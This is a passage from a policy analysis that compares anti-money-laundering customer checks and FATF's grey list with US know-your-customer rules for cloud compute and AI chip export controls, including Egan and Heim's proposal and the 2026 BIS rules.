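It is hard to say how much the police will lose, because the register wasn't in use long enough to judge its value. Six federal agencies tried it out, and their searches dropped sharply in October 2024. FinCEN officials partly blame court orders for the decline, but the first order came two months after the drop. American banks must still identify the owners of their business customers, but they can't compare the answers with a government record. A Florida company like Janford Realtor, the alleged front in the chip-smuggling case, no longer has to tell FinCEN who owns it.

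A register is also only as reliable as the information in it. If a company lists the owner's driver as its owner, a search will return the driver's name. As FATF's grades showed, few countries get good results from their laws on company ownership.

### Banks hardly distinguished between customers

Banks face heavier fines and closer supervision than the firms that sell companies, which might make them more careful. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested this by setting up real shell companies and using them to request accounts from banks around the world. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others looked harmless.

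The banks made little or no distinction between risky and harmless companies when deciding whether to reply, whether to offer an account and which identity documents to ask for. The amount of money on offer also made little difference. Findley and his co-authors suggest that banks follow fixed routines, so employees handle every inquiry in much the same way.

This finding fits poorly with the usual explanation that banks de-risk by weighing costs and benefits. Both can be true if different people make the decisions. A head office may weigh costs and benefits when it drops all money-transfer firms, while the employee who answers a stranger's email follows a script. The experiment covered only the first contact, so banks may have spotted some risky companies later, for example when money started to move.

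### Why most alarms are false

Even a careful bank has a problem with numbers, because criminals are rare. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are criminals. Its check catches 90% of the criminals and wrongly flags 1% of the honest customers:

100 × 90% = 90 true alarms
999,900 × 1% ≈ 10,000 false alarms

The bank gets about 10,090 alarms, of which 90, or 0.9%, correctly flag criminals and the rest flag honest customers. At two hours per alarm, the bank needs about 11 full-time employees to check them all.

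Cutting false alarms raises the share of correct alarms much more than catching more criminals does. If the check found all 100 criminals, the share would rise only to 1%. If the bank flagged 0.1% of honest customers instead of 1%, it would have 90 true alarms among about 1,090, or 8%. To do that, it needs better information about honest customers, such as what a furniture importer's payments normally look like.

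### Crying wolf

A bank that wants to avoid fines has a reason to flag more people instead. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models this. In the model, a bank monitors transactions, gets an imperfect signal of which ones are criminal, and chooses which to report. The government sees whether the bank reported a transaction but not what the bank knows, and decides how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if investigators later prove that an unreported transaction was money laundering, but never for reporting an honest customer.

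The same million customers can illustrate how the fine changes the bank's behaviour. Suppose that a report costs the bank $100 to prepare, and that the authorities will discover 10% of the criminals it doesn't report. The bank should report a customer if:

chance the customer is a criminal × 10% × fine > $100

A flagged customer has a 0.9% chance of being a criminal, so the bank reports flagged customers if the fine is above roughly $112,000. Among the 990,000 or so customers it didn't flag, ten are criminals, about one in 99,000, so it reports those customers only if the fine is above $99 million. With any fine in between, the bank reports only the 10,090 flagged customers. Above $99 million it reports all 1,000,000, and the authorities know no more than if it had reported nobody.

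No bank reports every customer, and the largest real fines were for failures that involved many customers. But a bank can get closer to reporting everyone by lowering its threshold for suspicion. If it caught 95 of the 100 criminals by flagging 5% of honest customers, it would send about 50,090 reports instead of 10,090. The authorities would have to read 40,000 more reports to catch five more criminals, and the share of correct reports would drop from 0.9% to 0.2%.

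Takáts recommends lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which would give them a reason to leave out the weakest ones. The model also implies, surprisingly, that fines should be lower for more harmful kinds of laundering, because the government will investigate those harder anyway, making a fine more likely. In the example, raising the chance of discovery from 10% to 20% would halve the fine at which the bank reports everyone, to about $50 million.

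Takáts found that American data fitted the model. In the decade or so before 2006, fines and reports rose while money-laundering prosecutions fell, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. This is fairly weak evidence, since prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks.

Research from Italy suggests otherwise. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up, and the increase was not limited to poor-quality reports. One explanation is that a bank can avoid a fine for failing to report just by filing, but an inspector who reads its files can see whether it is investigating its alerts properly.

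### What American investigators use

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, and another 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Nobody publishes the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators use. According to Baumann's *GAO: Make FinCEN Data Available to Financial Institutions* (2022), FinCEN has said it can't provide full data because it isn't sure what other agencies do with the reports.

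The nearest figure comes from the FBI. In five of its programmes, including those for complex financial crime and terrorism, about 20,100 of that year's reports named someone the bureau was investigating:

20,100 ÷ 4,800,000 = 0.4%

This is a poor estimate of how many reports are useful. It leaves out every other agency, and a report may become useful years later, when its subject comes under investigation. On the other hand, a matching name doesn't prove that an agent read the report. GAO measured the use of cash reports more directly, and found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to open about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023.

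Investigators value the archive. In 88.6% of the cases that the IRS's criminal investigators opened in 2025, the main suspect already appeared in at least one report of some kind from a bank or other business. But only 11.7% of their cases started with such a report. The reports are therefore much more useful for building a case against a known suspect than for finding a new one, though they do produce some new leads. According to the IRS, teams set up to read suspicious activity reports and similar filings seized $385.4 million over three years.

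### How much criminal money does the system stop?

The best-known estimate, from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that the whole system has less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the figures behind this. Authorities recover about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance, or about $100 for every dollar recovered.

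The $3 trillion is the least certain number, because criminals don't report their proceeds. Takáts cites a 2001 FBI estimate that between $600 billion and $1.5 trillion was laundered worldwide each year. Recoveries of $3 billion would be 0.5% of the lower figure and 0.2% of the higher one. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* quotes Europol's figure that the authorities confiscate about 2% of criminal proceeds, which is 20 times Pol's estimate but would still leave criminals with 98%.

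A more serious objection is that Pol's measure, the share of money seized, leaves out crimes that people don't commit because the money would be too hard to use. *Uncomfortable truths?*, an earlier article by Pol, calls this share an "interim proxy" for effectiveness. Officials also don't agree on what they are trying to achieve. Ferwerda (2018) asked policymakers and prosecutors around the EU, and their answers included reducing crime, confiscating assets, fighting tax evasion and complying with FATF's standards.

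The fees that launderers charge suggest how large the missing effect could be. Takáts cites estimates of 5–15% of the amount laundered. A drug dealer who pays 10% to launder $1 million loses $100,000, but at Pol's rate of seizure would lose an average of only $1,000 to the authorities. If banks' checks on customers account for even a tenth of the fee, they cost the dealer ten times as much as seizures do. Nobody knows how much of the fee is due to the checks, because criminals would pay something to hide their money anyway.

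Higher laundering costs also matter less to a criminal who can spend the cash directly on cars, rent and wages. *To Launder or Not to Launder* (Haak, 2025) includes this option in a model of how far anti-money-laundering policy discourages crime.

Mirko Nazzari and Peter Reuter reviewed the research and found no evidence that anti-money-laundering laws had deterred laundering, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025). One reason they give is that the United States and other rich countries never implemented important parts of the system themselves. *Anti-Money Laundering* (Judge and Kashyap, 2024) more cautiously concludes that the American system is expensive and "seems far from effective", although its effects are hard to measure. Regular estimates of launderers' fees would help, because fees should rise when a new check makes laundering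 harder.

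## What could customer checks at cloud providers achieve?

Checks on cloud providers' largest customers could produce far fewer false alarms than banks' checks, because these customers are few and each spends enough to justify a proper investigation. The checks would be much weaker against a company that splits its orders between providers, rents through a reseller or owns its chips. The United States now expects foreign data centres to check whether their customers are Chinese-owned, but a broader plan to make American cloud providers identify all their foreign customers has stalled.

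### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) is the most detailed proposal. It proposes that the US government require checks only on customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model. It suggests starting at the amount used to train models such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold in 2023. The government would revise it regularly, since better methods let developers do more with the same chips.

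The threshold counts total operations, so a customer can't avoid it by using fewer chips for longer. Providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert their bills into operations. Outside researchers put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. At the 40% of top speed assumed earlier, an H100 performs this many in an hour:

989 trillion × 40% × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸

A customer would therefore reach the threshold after about 14 million chip-hours, which would take 58 days with 10,000 H100s. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, or about day 29 and day 47. The provider would cut off a customer who reached 100% without passing the checks. They expect most checks to happen before any warning, because customers negotiate with the provider's sales staff before renting thousands of chips.

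The checks are similar to a bank's. The provider would collect a corporate customer's registration papers and directors' names, identify its beneficial owners, and check this information against government registers. It would also ask what the computing power was for and whether the customer planned to sublet it, then watch for use that didn't match its answers.

Providers would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible signs include being on a sanctions list, board members with strong ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to such a country, and funding from an unclear source. Another possible sign, taken directly from FATF, is that the customer comes from a country on its black list. This sign would add little to the chip controls, because China, their main target, isn't on that list.

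A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme and could fine providers and order them to suspend a customer. Egan and Heim argue from the history of banking that the unit must actually impose the fines. American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston had to pay $500,000 in 1985.

Egan and Heim proposed that only organisations on the Entity List should need a licence to rent above the threshold. They argued against banning all Chinese companies from renting, because a ban would make American providers lose business and encourage China to build its own capacity or rent elsewhere.

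### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to check every foreign customer. Providers would have had to record each customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, and verify the identity of the customer and any beneficial owners. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to run the same checks, and American providers would have had to drop any reseller that refused.

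Providers would also have had to tell the department if a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The presidential order behind this duty set a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations, nearly three times the number needed to train the 400-billion-parameter model described earlier. The department could have restricted accounts for a particular customer, or for a whole country whose residents often misused American cloud services.

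The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order behind the AI reports in January 2025. The identity checks go back to an order he signed in January 2021, so his administration could still revive them.

### What the 2026 rules require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has put customer checks into its conditions for exporting chips. Under its January 2026 rule on sales to China, a seller of H200s or similar chips must give BIS the buyer's own description of its know-your-customer procedures. The seller must also list any planned remote users who are in, or have a parent company in, China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

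A buyer that rents out the chips must promise not to pass on the weights of models trained on them to anyone the licence application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. This condition deals with the risk that a customer will finish training, download the model and leave, which controls on access alone don't prevent.

BIS requires an independent American laboratory with no financial stake in the sale to test samples from each shipment of chips, but it does not require an independent body to test the buyer's customer checks. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" what applicants certify. Customer checks will be harder to confirm than a chip's performance, which a laboratory in California can measure in an afternoon, because American officials will struggle to find out who is logging in to a data centre in Shenzhen.

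The November 2026 rule extends customer checks to data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects operators to carry out "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in D:5 countries or Macau. In practice, an operator in Johor will have to ask each sizeable customer for its chain of owners, find out whether it resells computing power, and add up how much goes to Chinese companies. BIS may put foreign companies involved in evasion on the Entity List.

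| Scheme | Customers to check | What triggers the main duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's proposal | All | Enough operations to train a frontier model | Not adopted |
| Commerce Department, January 2024 | Foreign customers of American providers | Opening any account | Apparently never finalised |
| January 2026 rule | Remote users of chips sold to China and Macau | A licence application | In force |
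| November 2026 rule | Customers of foreign data centres | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies from D:5 countries or Macau | In force |

The November rule works through exports, so it appears not to cover chips that never leave the United States. A data centre in Malaysia may need a licence to provide 2,000 H100s to a Chinese company, while a data centre in Virginia could provide the same service without a licence, unless another control applied. The 2024 proposal would at least have required the Virginia provider to establish who the customer was.

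### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could close that gap with the Remote Access Security Act. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bill would let the government extend export controls to remote access where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then regulate chip rentals directly instead of attaching conditions to chip sales. It would still have to write the rules and decide what providers must check.

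The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate referred it to its banking committee, which also received a Senate version that Senator David McCormick had introduced in December 2025.

The Remote Access Security Act may yet pass as part of the annual defence bill. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) quotes Senator Jim Banks as saying in December that the defence bill contained export-control legislation from McCormick and others. Banks did not name the Act, and McCormick could have contributed something else. According to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), the two export-control bills that Senate Republicans had agreed to include by September concerned tracking chips and controlling the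 machines that make them.

### Who counts as a barred customer?

The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricts chip sales, and now rentals, to a company if it or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.

A beneficial-ownership check looks for people instead, usually those with at least 25% of the company. The two tests can give opposite answers about the same customer:

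| Customer | Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent? | Beneficial owners |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai company with thousands of small shareholders | Yes | Possibly nobody with 25% |
| Singapore company that belongs entirely to a Chinese citizen living there | No | The Chinese citizen |
| Singapore company, 40% held by a Beijing company and 60% by a Singaporean | Probably not | The Singaporean, and anyone with at least 62.5% of the Beijing company |
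| Front company in the name of a paid stand-in | Apparently not | The stand-in, unless the provider digs further |

The 62.5% in the third row is how much of the Beijing company someone would need to own to hold 25% of the Singapore company indirectly, since the Beijing company owns 40% of it (25% ÷ 40%). BIS expects data centres to find out about that 40% stake, even though it probably doesn't bar the customer. The stake could still matter if the Beijing company controls the customer by other means, such as a contract or the right to appoint directors.

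The headquarters test is quick for a well-known company such as Alibaba, because anyone can find out where it is based. The test also avoids treating people as suspects because of their nationality. But a company can move its headquarters, as the AI start-up Manus did in 2025 when it left China for Singapore. If a company's engineers, investors and customers stay behind, a provider may have to decide whether the new address is really the company's headquarters.

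The test can also be stricter for a Chinese company's purchases abroad than for those in China. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS considers applications to send H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai case by case, but refuses by default if the same company wants them for its subsidiary in Malaysia. A provider therefore can't assume that a customer who legally received chips in China may also buy them elsewhere.

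### What became of the affiliates rule

BIS has suspended a third ownership test, for companies connected to those on the Entity List. According to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), the agency published a rule on 30 September 2025 that automatically restricted any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. The rule added listed companies' stakes together, so two owning 30% and 20% would have been enough.

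Ownership also passed down a chain. Suppose a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C. Multiplying the shares, as a bank does when it looks for beneficial owners, gives the listed company an indirect stake of only 25% in C:

50% × 50% = 25%

Under the affiliates rule, B would have become a restricted company because of its owner, and C would have become one because of B.

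The rule lasted about six weeks. BIS suspended it on 10 November 2025, initially until 9 November 2026. Shortly before the suspension was due to end, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it through 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the US-China trade truce. The definition of a barred company therefore depends partly on the state of trade talks, which makes it hard for a provider to design lasting checks.

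For AI chips, the headquarters test already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so the pause matters more for listed companies based elsewhere, such as Megaspeed in Singapore. If Megaspeed opened a new subsidiary in the Philippines, its listing would not automatically cover the subsidiary while the rule is suspended, although a careful seller would treat the connection as a warning.

BIS estimated that a year's suspension would save exporters only 245 licence applications. That estimate leaves out most of the work, because exporters would have had to check the owners of many customers to find the few who needed a licence.

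### How many alarms would be false?

In the earlier banking example, fewer than 1% of alarms correctly identified criminals. The result is much better for a rule limited to very large cloud customers. Suppose there are 2,000 of them, and 20 are fronts for companies that should not have access. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many fronts rent chips. As in the banking example, the checks catch 90% of the guilty and wrongly flag 1% of the honest:

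20 × 90% = 18 true alarms
1,980 × 1% ≈ 20 false alarms

Of about 38 alarms, 18 (47%) are correct. If investigators spent 200 hours on each alarm, a hundred times as long as the bank did, the work would occupy only about four people for a year.

The checks are no better than the bank's. The result improves because one large cloud customer in 100 is a front in this example, while only one bank customer in 10,000 was a criminal. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows how much depends on them:

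| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Only 2 of the 2,000 customers are fronts | about 2 | 20 | 8% |
| The checks catch half of the fronts | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| The checks wrongly flag 5% of honest customers | 18 | 99 | 15% |

All three changes are plausible. Fronts may be rarer than one in 100, especially if they keep their orders small to stay out of the 2,000 customers the provider examines. The checks may catch fewer than 90% of fronts, because a front with millions of dollars to spend can also afford a real office, a website and a local director. False alarms could easily exceed 1%, because many honest AI start-ups have investors in several countries.

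Missing one customer also does more damage at a cloud provider than at a bank. A bank that misses one drug dealer lets through a tiny part of the drug trade, whereas a single front company renting 10,000 H100s could train the 400-billion-parameter model in about 15 weeks.

### What a cloud provider can do that a bank can't

The first advantage is that large computing customers bring in enough revenue to cover thorough checks. At an illustrative $3 an hour each, 760 H100s cost about $20 million a year to rent, and a $50,000 investigation of the customer would equal 0.25% of that. The same investigation would have used up most of the $60,000 a year that the small money-transfer firm in the earlier example earned its bank. A cloud provider therefore has little reason to refuse such a large customer just to save on checks, though it may still refuse for fear of penalties.

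When Egan and Heim wrote, a few large American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, dominated the market. Regulators can inspect a handful of firms closely. The growth of neoclouds has since made supervision harder, but it is still a far smaller job than supervising every bank or every firm that sells shell companies.

Providers also measure use precisely. They know which chips a customer ran, for how many hours and how the chips were connected, whereas a bank can see that $2 million went to a supplier but not whether any goods exist. Providers can't tell from these records how many of the hours went into one finished model, because developers also run trials. Egan and Heim estimate that total use may be two to four times that of the final training run. For a safety threshold, overestimating the final run is better than underestimating it, because the checks then happen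 earlier.

Finally, a provider can stop the service at any moment. A government can't take back a chip once it has approved the export, but a provider can reassign a rented chip to another customer within the hour. However, the barred customer keeps whatever it has already saved. If the provider cuts it off on day 50 of a 58-day training run, the customer may have a usable model and need only a little more computing power to finish it. Checks before the rental starts are therefore much more useful than checks after an alert.

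The low threshold in the November rule loses some of these advantages. Egan and Heim expected nearly all customers to fall either far below their threshold or well above it, which would leave few doubtful cases. A customer with 760 H100s would need about two years to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training took. Many ordinary businesses could want that much computing power, so data centres will have to examine more companies, and a smaller share of them will probably be fronts. BIS has a reason for the lower figure, because it also worries about customers who run finished models, which Egan and Heim left out of their scheme.

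### Customers that providers can't see

A reseller can hide the real user from the company that owns the chips. Suppose a data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a cloud firm in Singapore, which rents half of them to a company in Shenzhen. The data centre's customer is Singaporean, but the November rule covers access that a data centre provides "directly or indirectly", so the data centre's operator needs to know about the second contract. The reseller may not want to give its customer list to a company that could compete for those customers.

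Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information to catch customers who split an order between several of them, though they acknowledge that this may break antitrust law. They want the authorities to publish guidance on this, as the authorities did for sharing warnings about cyberattacks.

Two cloud providers could use private set intersection to find customers they share without revealing the rest of their lists to each other. Each provider encrypts its list of customers, owners and bank accounts, and a calculation on the encrypted lists shows only the entries that appear on both. This would catch a company that used the same name, owner or bank account with both providers, but not one that set up a separate front company for each.

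Egan and Heim hoped that the American register of company owners, then due to open in January 2024, would make front companies easier to spot. American companies have since been exempted, which removes most of that help. The shell-company experiments also suggest that firms don't always check customers, even when a rule requires it.

Some developers own their data centres and so don't need a cloud provider. Egan and Heim raise the possibility of making these companies keep records of their own large training runs, but leave the details to further research. This could work for an American company that the government can inspect, but it would do nothing about smuggled chips in a private data centre in China.

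Customer checks would only partly cover foreign clouds. The November rule reaches foreign operators because they want American chips, but a Chinese provider using Huawei's chips doesn't have that reason to cooperate. Nobody has a complete list of the facilities to check. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity, enough for about 7,000 H100s each. They want an international body, modelled on FATF, to agree on common standards so that customers can't move to the country with the weakest checks.

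### What are the chips doing?

A provider that knows who its customer is may still not know what the customer is computing. Cloud contracts usually protect the customer's data, and some providers offer "confidential computing", in which the hardware encrypts data so that the provider can't read it. Egan and Heim would rely on signs the provider can see, such as how many chips the customer wants and how it wants them connected. They also suggest studying network traffic to tell whether the customer is training a model or running one.

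The November rule's exemption for recommender systems makes this problem urgent. Demand for recommendations should rise and fall with the time of day, while training a large language model uses chips heavily around the clock. But recommender systems also need training, which can look like any other training job from outside. The operator could ask the customer for a written promise about how it will use the chips, then compare the pattern of use with that promise. This would expose careless cheating but probably not careful cheating.

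Customers might eventually be able to prove what they ran without showing the provider their data or code. Egan and Heim mention "proof of training" as one possibility. A company that claimed the exemption could use it as evidence. The technique was still an idea in their 2023 paper, and they said researchers had yet to explore a similar proof for running finished models.

### Objections from industry and civil liberties

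Technology companies worry that foreign customers will see American products as tools of the US government. In a letter quoted by Roll Call, industry signatories led by a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI opposed a bill to track chips. They warned that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" would do harm. The same concern applies to cloud checks, since a German carmaker, for example, may not want its provider to report its plans to Washington.

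Egan and Heim accept that the United States could lose privacy-minded customers if it acted alone. They propose involving allies and setting the threshold high enough to exempt nearly every business. That is a good answer for the carmaker if it rents a few hundred chips, but a less convincing one for a foreign AI company that competes with American ones. Such a company would have to tell an American provider, which may be building rival models, what its next training run is for. Providers could reduce this concern by separating the compliance staff who see such information from their AI teams.

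Cost is a stronger objection to the 2024 proposal than to checks on large customers. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on financial-crime compliance in 2022, and much of a bank's compliance work involves customers who bring in little money. Identifying every foreigner who rents a small server for a few dollars a month would create the same problem. The proposal let the department exempt providers that ran good programmes against abuse, but a small provider might have found such a programme as expensive as the checks.

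The privacy objection is also strongest against a rule that covers every account. A journalist or dissident may need to put a website on a foreign server without giving a name that hackers could steal or a government could demand. For small servers, defenders of the 2024 proposal could reply with some force that criminals use the same anonymity to launch cyberattacks. They don't need that reply for AI chips, because a customer who spends $20 million a year on computing power is almost certainly a company, and has already given its bank the same ownership details.

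Checks on large customers can still be unfair to individuals. Egan and Heim's warning signs include managers with current links to research institutions in a country of concern, which could apply to a Chinese-born professor who helps run a Canadian start-up. They propose reporting such signs to the government, but a nervous provider could easily treat them as grounds for refusing service. A right to hear the reason and correct mistakes would help. Banks can't offer this for suspicious activity reports, which are secret, but a cloud provider can usually ask a customer about its ownership.

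Another risk is that the government will find new uses for the system. Egan and Heim present this as a benefit, since the same checks could later enforce safety rules on American developers. Someone who distrusts the government could reasonably see it as a way for officials to decide who may train an AI model. Congress could limit that risk by writing the permitted uses into law and setting a deadline for providers to delete the records of customers who pass the checks.

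## Where does the comparison hold, and how do the American rules measure up?

The comparison with FATF holds best for customer checks and the behaviour of cautious firms. It is weakest on the purpose of a listing, because FATF lists a country to change how that country behaves, while the United States listed Malaysia mainly to keep chips from China. The November 2026 rule covers intermediaries well, but it has few of the features that help a country earn removal from a FATF list.

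### Reform or denial

FATF's list works if the listed country improves, for example if Kenya's prosecutors bring more laundering cases and its company records become reliable. The chip controls work if fewer chips reach barred users, wherever those users get them. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the aim bluntly in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Actual policy is softer, because BIS has been willing to license some chips for China since January, but it doesn't depend on reform in Malaysia or Brazil.

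This makes displacement a bigger problem for BIS than for FATF. If Kenya reforms and its launderers move to another country, FATF has still gained one sound financial system. If Malaysia stops every smuggler and they all move to the Philippines, China gets as many chips as before.

It also makes the harm to honest firms harder to justify. When foreign banks pull back from a grey-listed country, the lost money at least puts pressure on the government that FATF wants to change. Denying chips to a Malaysian hospital doesn't reduce China's supply. This helps BIS only if the hospital complains and the Malaysian government responds by catching smugglers.

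BIS has less reason to discourage over-compliance towards Chinese customers than FATF has to discourage it among banks. A bank that drops a money-transfer firm may push the firm's customers into cash, which the police can't follow. A seller that refuses to let a data centre rent 50 chips to a Chinese retailer treats the retailer unfairly, but still helps to deny China computing power.

### One government or forty members

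FATF's 40 members decide by consensus, which is slow and encourages bargaining, but a country rarely comes off the list because one government has changed its mind. The United States can add a country within days and remove it just as quickly. It abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule two days before companies had to comply, and it has twice postponed a rule on companies tied to the Entity List.

A customs service that catches smugglers takes years to build, so a government will invest in one only if it expects the listing to last. If it thinks there is an even chance that Washington will drop the list, it has roughly half as much to gain from reform. BIS should therefore probably expect less success than FATF has had in getting countries to change their laws.

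*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who said of the November rule that they had never seen "a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". When the Treasury and the National Security Council write a BIS rule, a foreign government can't be sure whom it needs to satisfy.

But a government that acts alone can still publish its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates other countries' aviation regulators against international safety standards. Airlines from a country that fails can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add any. Malaysia failed in November 2019 and passed again in October 2022. The American government decided both times, and Malaysia knew which standards it had to meet.

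### Counting chips and counting money

BIS could control hardware better than the poor record of bank checks suggests, provided that someone physically looks for the chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips come from a few designers and one main manufacturer, whereas more than 11,000 institutions use SWIFT and a launderer needs only one careless bank. Chips are also easier to trace than money, because a chip keeps its serial number in any warehouse. If a restaurant deposits $9,000 in real takings and $1,000 in drug money, nobody can tell which dollars in the account came from drugs.

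The advantage shrinks further down the supply chain. Chip designers sell to server makers, which sell to distributors and cloud companies, and front companies usually appear at that end.

Rented computing power is much more like money. A customer can use one provider's chips this week and another's next week, and nothing in the finished model shows where it was trained. The banking evidence therefore applies better to the data-centre half of the November rule than to the country list.

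### Installed chips and new generations

A New York bank can cut a Nepalese bank's credit line within days, so a grey listing can take away something the country already has. A chip listing mostly limits what a country can add. Suppose a country has 200,000 advanced chips and planned to buy another 100,000 this year, and licensing halves its purchases:

200,000 + 50,000 = 250,000

It ends the year with 17% fewer chips than it planned, but 25% more than it started with. The pressure builds slowly, except on data centres that depend on loans, because their lenders can withdraw as quickly as any other bank.

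It also means that BIS has the most leverage before a sale. Its threat of "future export restrictions" against data centres that already serve Chinese companies matters only if those data centres want more chips.

New chips arrive faster than FATF reviews countries. The H100 went on sale in 2022, and the B200, which has more than twice its TPP, shipped in large numbers in 2025. A country that spent two years and eight months on a chip list, as South Africa did on the grey list, could miss the move from one to the other. If BIS copied FATF's timetable of a year's observation and two or more years of reform, even a country that met every requirement would come off the list a chip generation behind. A chip list would need reviews every few months and a much shorter reform plan.

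The same speed makes delay more useful against smugglers than against launderers. A launderer loses little by waiting a year for clean money, but a Chinese developer who waits a year for a smuggled chip gets one that its competitors may be about to replace. A control that slows diversion without stopping it can therefore be more useful than we would expect from the banking evidence.

### The Huawei alternative

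In April 2025 seven Republican senators warned that the Diffusion Rule would lead countries to turn to "unregulated, cheap" Chinese substitutes, according to *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block. A grey-listed country has no comparable alternative to the big dollar and euro banks.

Huawei has too few chips to threaten American sales in Malaysia much yet. It matters more in China, where a developer that loses access to Nvidia can buy from Huawei instead. If the developer replaces 10,000 H100s with 10,000 chips that have 40% of their performance, it loses 60% of its computing power. Counting the Nvidia chips that BIS keeps out of China therefore overstates how much computing power China loses. Once Huawei can make more chips, each country on the list becomes another possible customer, which is a reason to keep the list short.

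### Scoring the three systems

Congress requires export rules to be "transparent, predictable, and timely", as the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in the Diffusion Rule. The table below grades each system as written, using a longer set of tests drawn from what helped or hurt countries on FATF's list.

| Feature | FATF's grey list | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
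| Published criteria | Yes | Partly | No |
| Warning before listing | Yes | Partly | No |
| Action plan | Yes | Partly | None in the rule's summary |
| Defined way off the list | Yes | Partly | None in the rule's summary |
| Graduated consequences | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Protection against over-compliance | Partly | Yes, for small buyers | Partly |
| Route for trustworthy firms | Partly | Yes | Partly |
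| Reach over intermediaries | Yes | Partly | Yes |

FATF publishes its thresholds, while one of the Diffusion Rule's two tests was too vague for a government to know whether it passed. BIS states no measure of risk in the November rule.

FATF normally gives a country a year to improve before listing it. BIS assigned countries to tiers in the Diffusion Rule with no such period. Companies had four months to prepare and could comment, but comments were due the day compliance was to begin. The November rule took effect three days after BIS put it on public display, with a 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster. Jenner & Block had named controls on Southeast Asia in 2025 as one possible replacement for the Diffusion Rule, but a law firm's prediction gave governments little to act on.

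FATF's action plans can be specific. Nepal's plan, as FATF (2026) summarises it, includes identifying and punishing large illegal money-transfer businesses without making it harder for ordinary people to use financial services. Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-tier government could double its country's cap by giving security assurances, but these terms were standard and not tailored to each country's weaknesses. The summary of the November rule lists no tasks for the five governments.

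A country leaves the grey list by completing its plan and passing an inspection. The Diffusion Rule's tests gave middle-tier governments a rough idea of what the top tier required. In its summary of the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains who can add a country but gives no matching procedure for removing one.

FATF's consequences rise in steps, from review to the grey list, the black list and countermeasures. The Diffusion Rule also had steps, with different limits for different tiers and order sizes. The November rule has no steps between naming a country and not naming it. BIS lists harsher measures for countries that "tolerate evasion", but the summary doesn't match each measure to a particular failing.

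FATF warns against de-risking, a form of over-compliance, but can't penalise a bank that ignores the warning. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders would have helped the buyers that sellers are most likely to drop. The November rule protects small rentals and recommender systems, but not small orders.

A bank may serve any good customer in a grey-listed country, but the customer can't get an official certificate to show the bank. The Diffusion Rule offered companies such a certificate, called validated end-user status. The November rule has an easier route only for companies with American headquarters. BIS could offer a similar route to careful local companies too, as it did in 2024 when it first opened validated end-user status to data centres.

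FATF's standards apply to intermediaries such as banks, lawyers and estate agents through national law. The Diffusion Rule put conditions on approved companies and top-tier buyers, but not on most ordinary rentals. The November rule covers indirect access, later changes of use, chip factories and chip packagers. Its main gap is data centres in the United States.

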